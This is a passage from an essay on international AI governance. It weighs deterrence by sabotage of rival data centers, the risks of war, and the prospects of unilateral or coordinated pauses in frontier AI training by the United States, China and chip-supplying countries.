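4. Missiles or aircraft destroy the data centers.

The threat of sabotage could restrain even a government that doubts the danger. In the example above, a government that put the danger at 10% valued racing alone at 90 and a mutual halt at 60. Suppose sabotage would leave it with 40, because it would lose its investment but avoid a catastrophe. It would prefer to halt if it thought the chance of successful sabotage was above 60%. The threat can therefore work on a government that puts the danger below the 40% threshold, where inspections alone could not.

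Sabotaging another country's AI projects could start a war. A country whose data centers were attacked might not believe that AI was the only target, and it might have nuclear weapons. Deterrence also depends on each side knowing what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when a training run becomes a bid for dominance. An attacker may therefore strike an ordinary project, or wait for certainty and act too late.

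Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that rivals will have good reasons to sabotage such projects whether or not anyone has a policy about it, so governments should keep the situation as stable as possible. They recommend agreeing on a clear escalation ladder, building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside to prevent attacks based on a misunderstanding. Most of the pressure would come from covert actions.

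The reply is fairly convincing about covert sabotage, which countries have used before without going to war. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But it only delayed Iran, and a superpower would repair the damage and improve its security. Its rival would eventually have to choose between accepting defeat and bombing, and the danger of war is greatest at that point. The scheme also restrains only a country that tries to pull ahead. If both sides advanced together and watched each other closely, neither would have a reason to attack, and both might end up with strong AI.

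Governments might combine sabotage with an agreement. The Harris brothers think the United States should prepare enforcement tools now so that a later deal would hold. When Shapira asked whether these should include bombs for rogue data centers, Jeremie Harris answered that "certain things don't have to be said". Saying less in public might avoid provoking China, but a threat deters only those who know about it, so somebody would have to tell China about it privately.

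### What one state could do alone

A pause by the United States alone would stop most of the world's leading developers, but only for as long as the American lead lasted. Scher and colleagues estimate that lead at about six months, and the AI Futures Project estimates it at 12. Washington could probably extend it somewhat by tightening chip controls and improving security at American companies, both of which would slow Chinese progress. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. The pause would also have to cover American companies' training abroad, or they would move the work to their data centers in the Gulf.

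Pausing for longer than the lead lasts would be much harder to justify, because the United States would be halting while its rival raced. In the example above, if one country racing alone has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, staying out is better only if a second racer would raise that chance above 83%. If the United States wanted to stop but feared being overtaken, it could pass a law requiring American companies to halt for as long as inspectors confirmed that Chinese companies had halted too. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill depends on new federal rules, not on what China does.

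Countries without leading developers can do less about training but may have influence over chips. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind in London, although Google could move the work elsewhere. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling its lithography machines, which would limit the growth of chip production everywhere. Existing machines would keep running for a while, and the United States would put intense pressure on Dutch ministers. Taiwan could cut off most of the supply of advanced chips almost at once, but it depends on the United States for its defence.

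China could stop frontier training first and let foreign inspectors confirm it, an option that American critics of a halt rarely consider. American companies would then keep their lead, and the US government could no longer argue that slowing down would let China win. Chinese leaders would have to take the risk that the United States would not follow, and they have given no sign of considering such a move.
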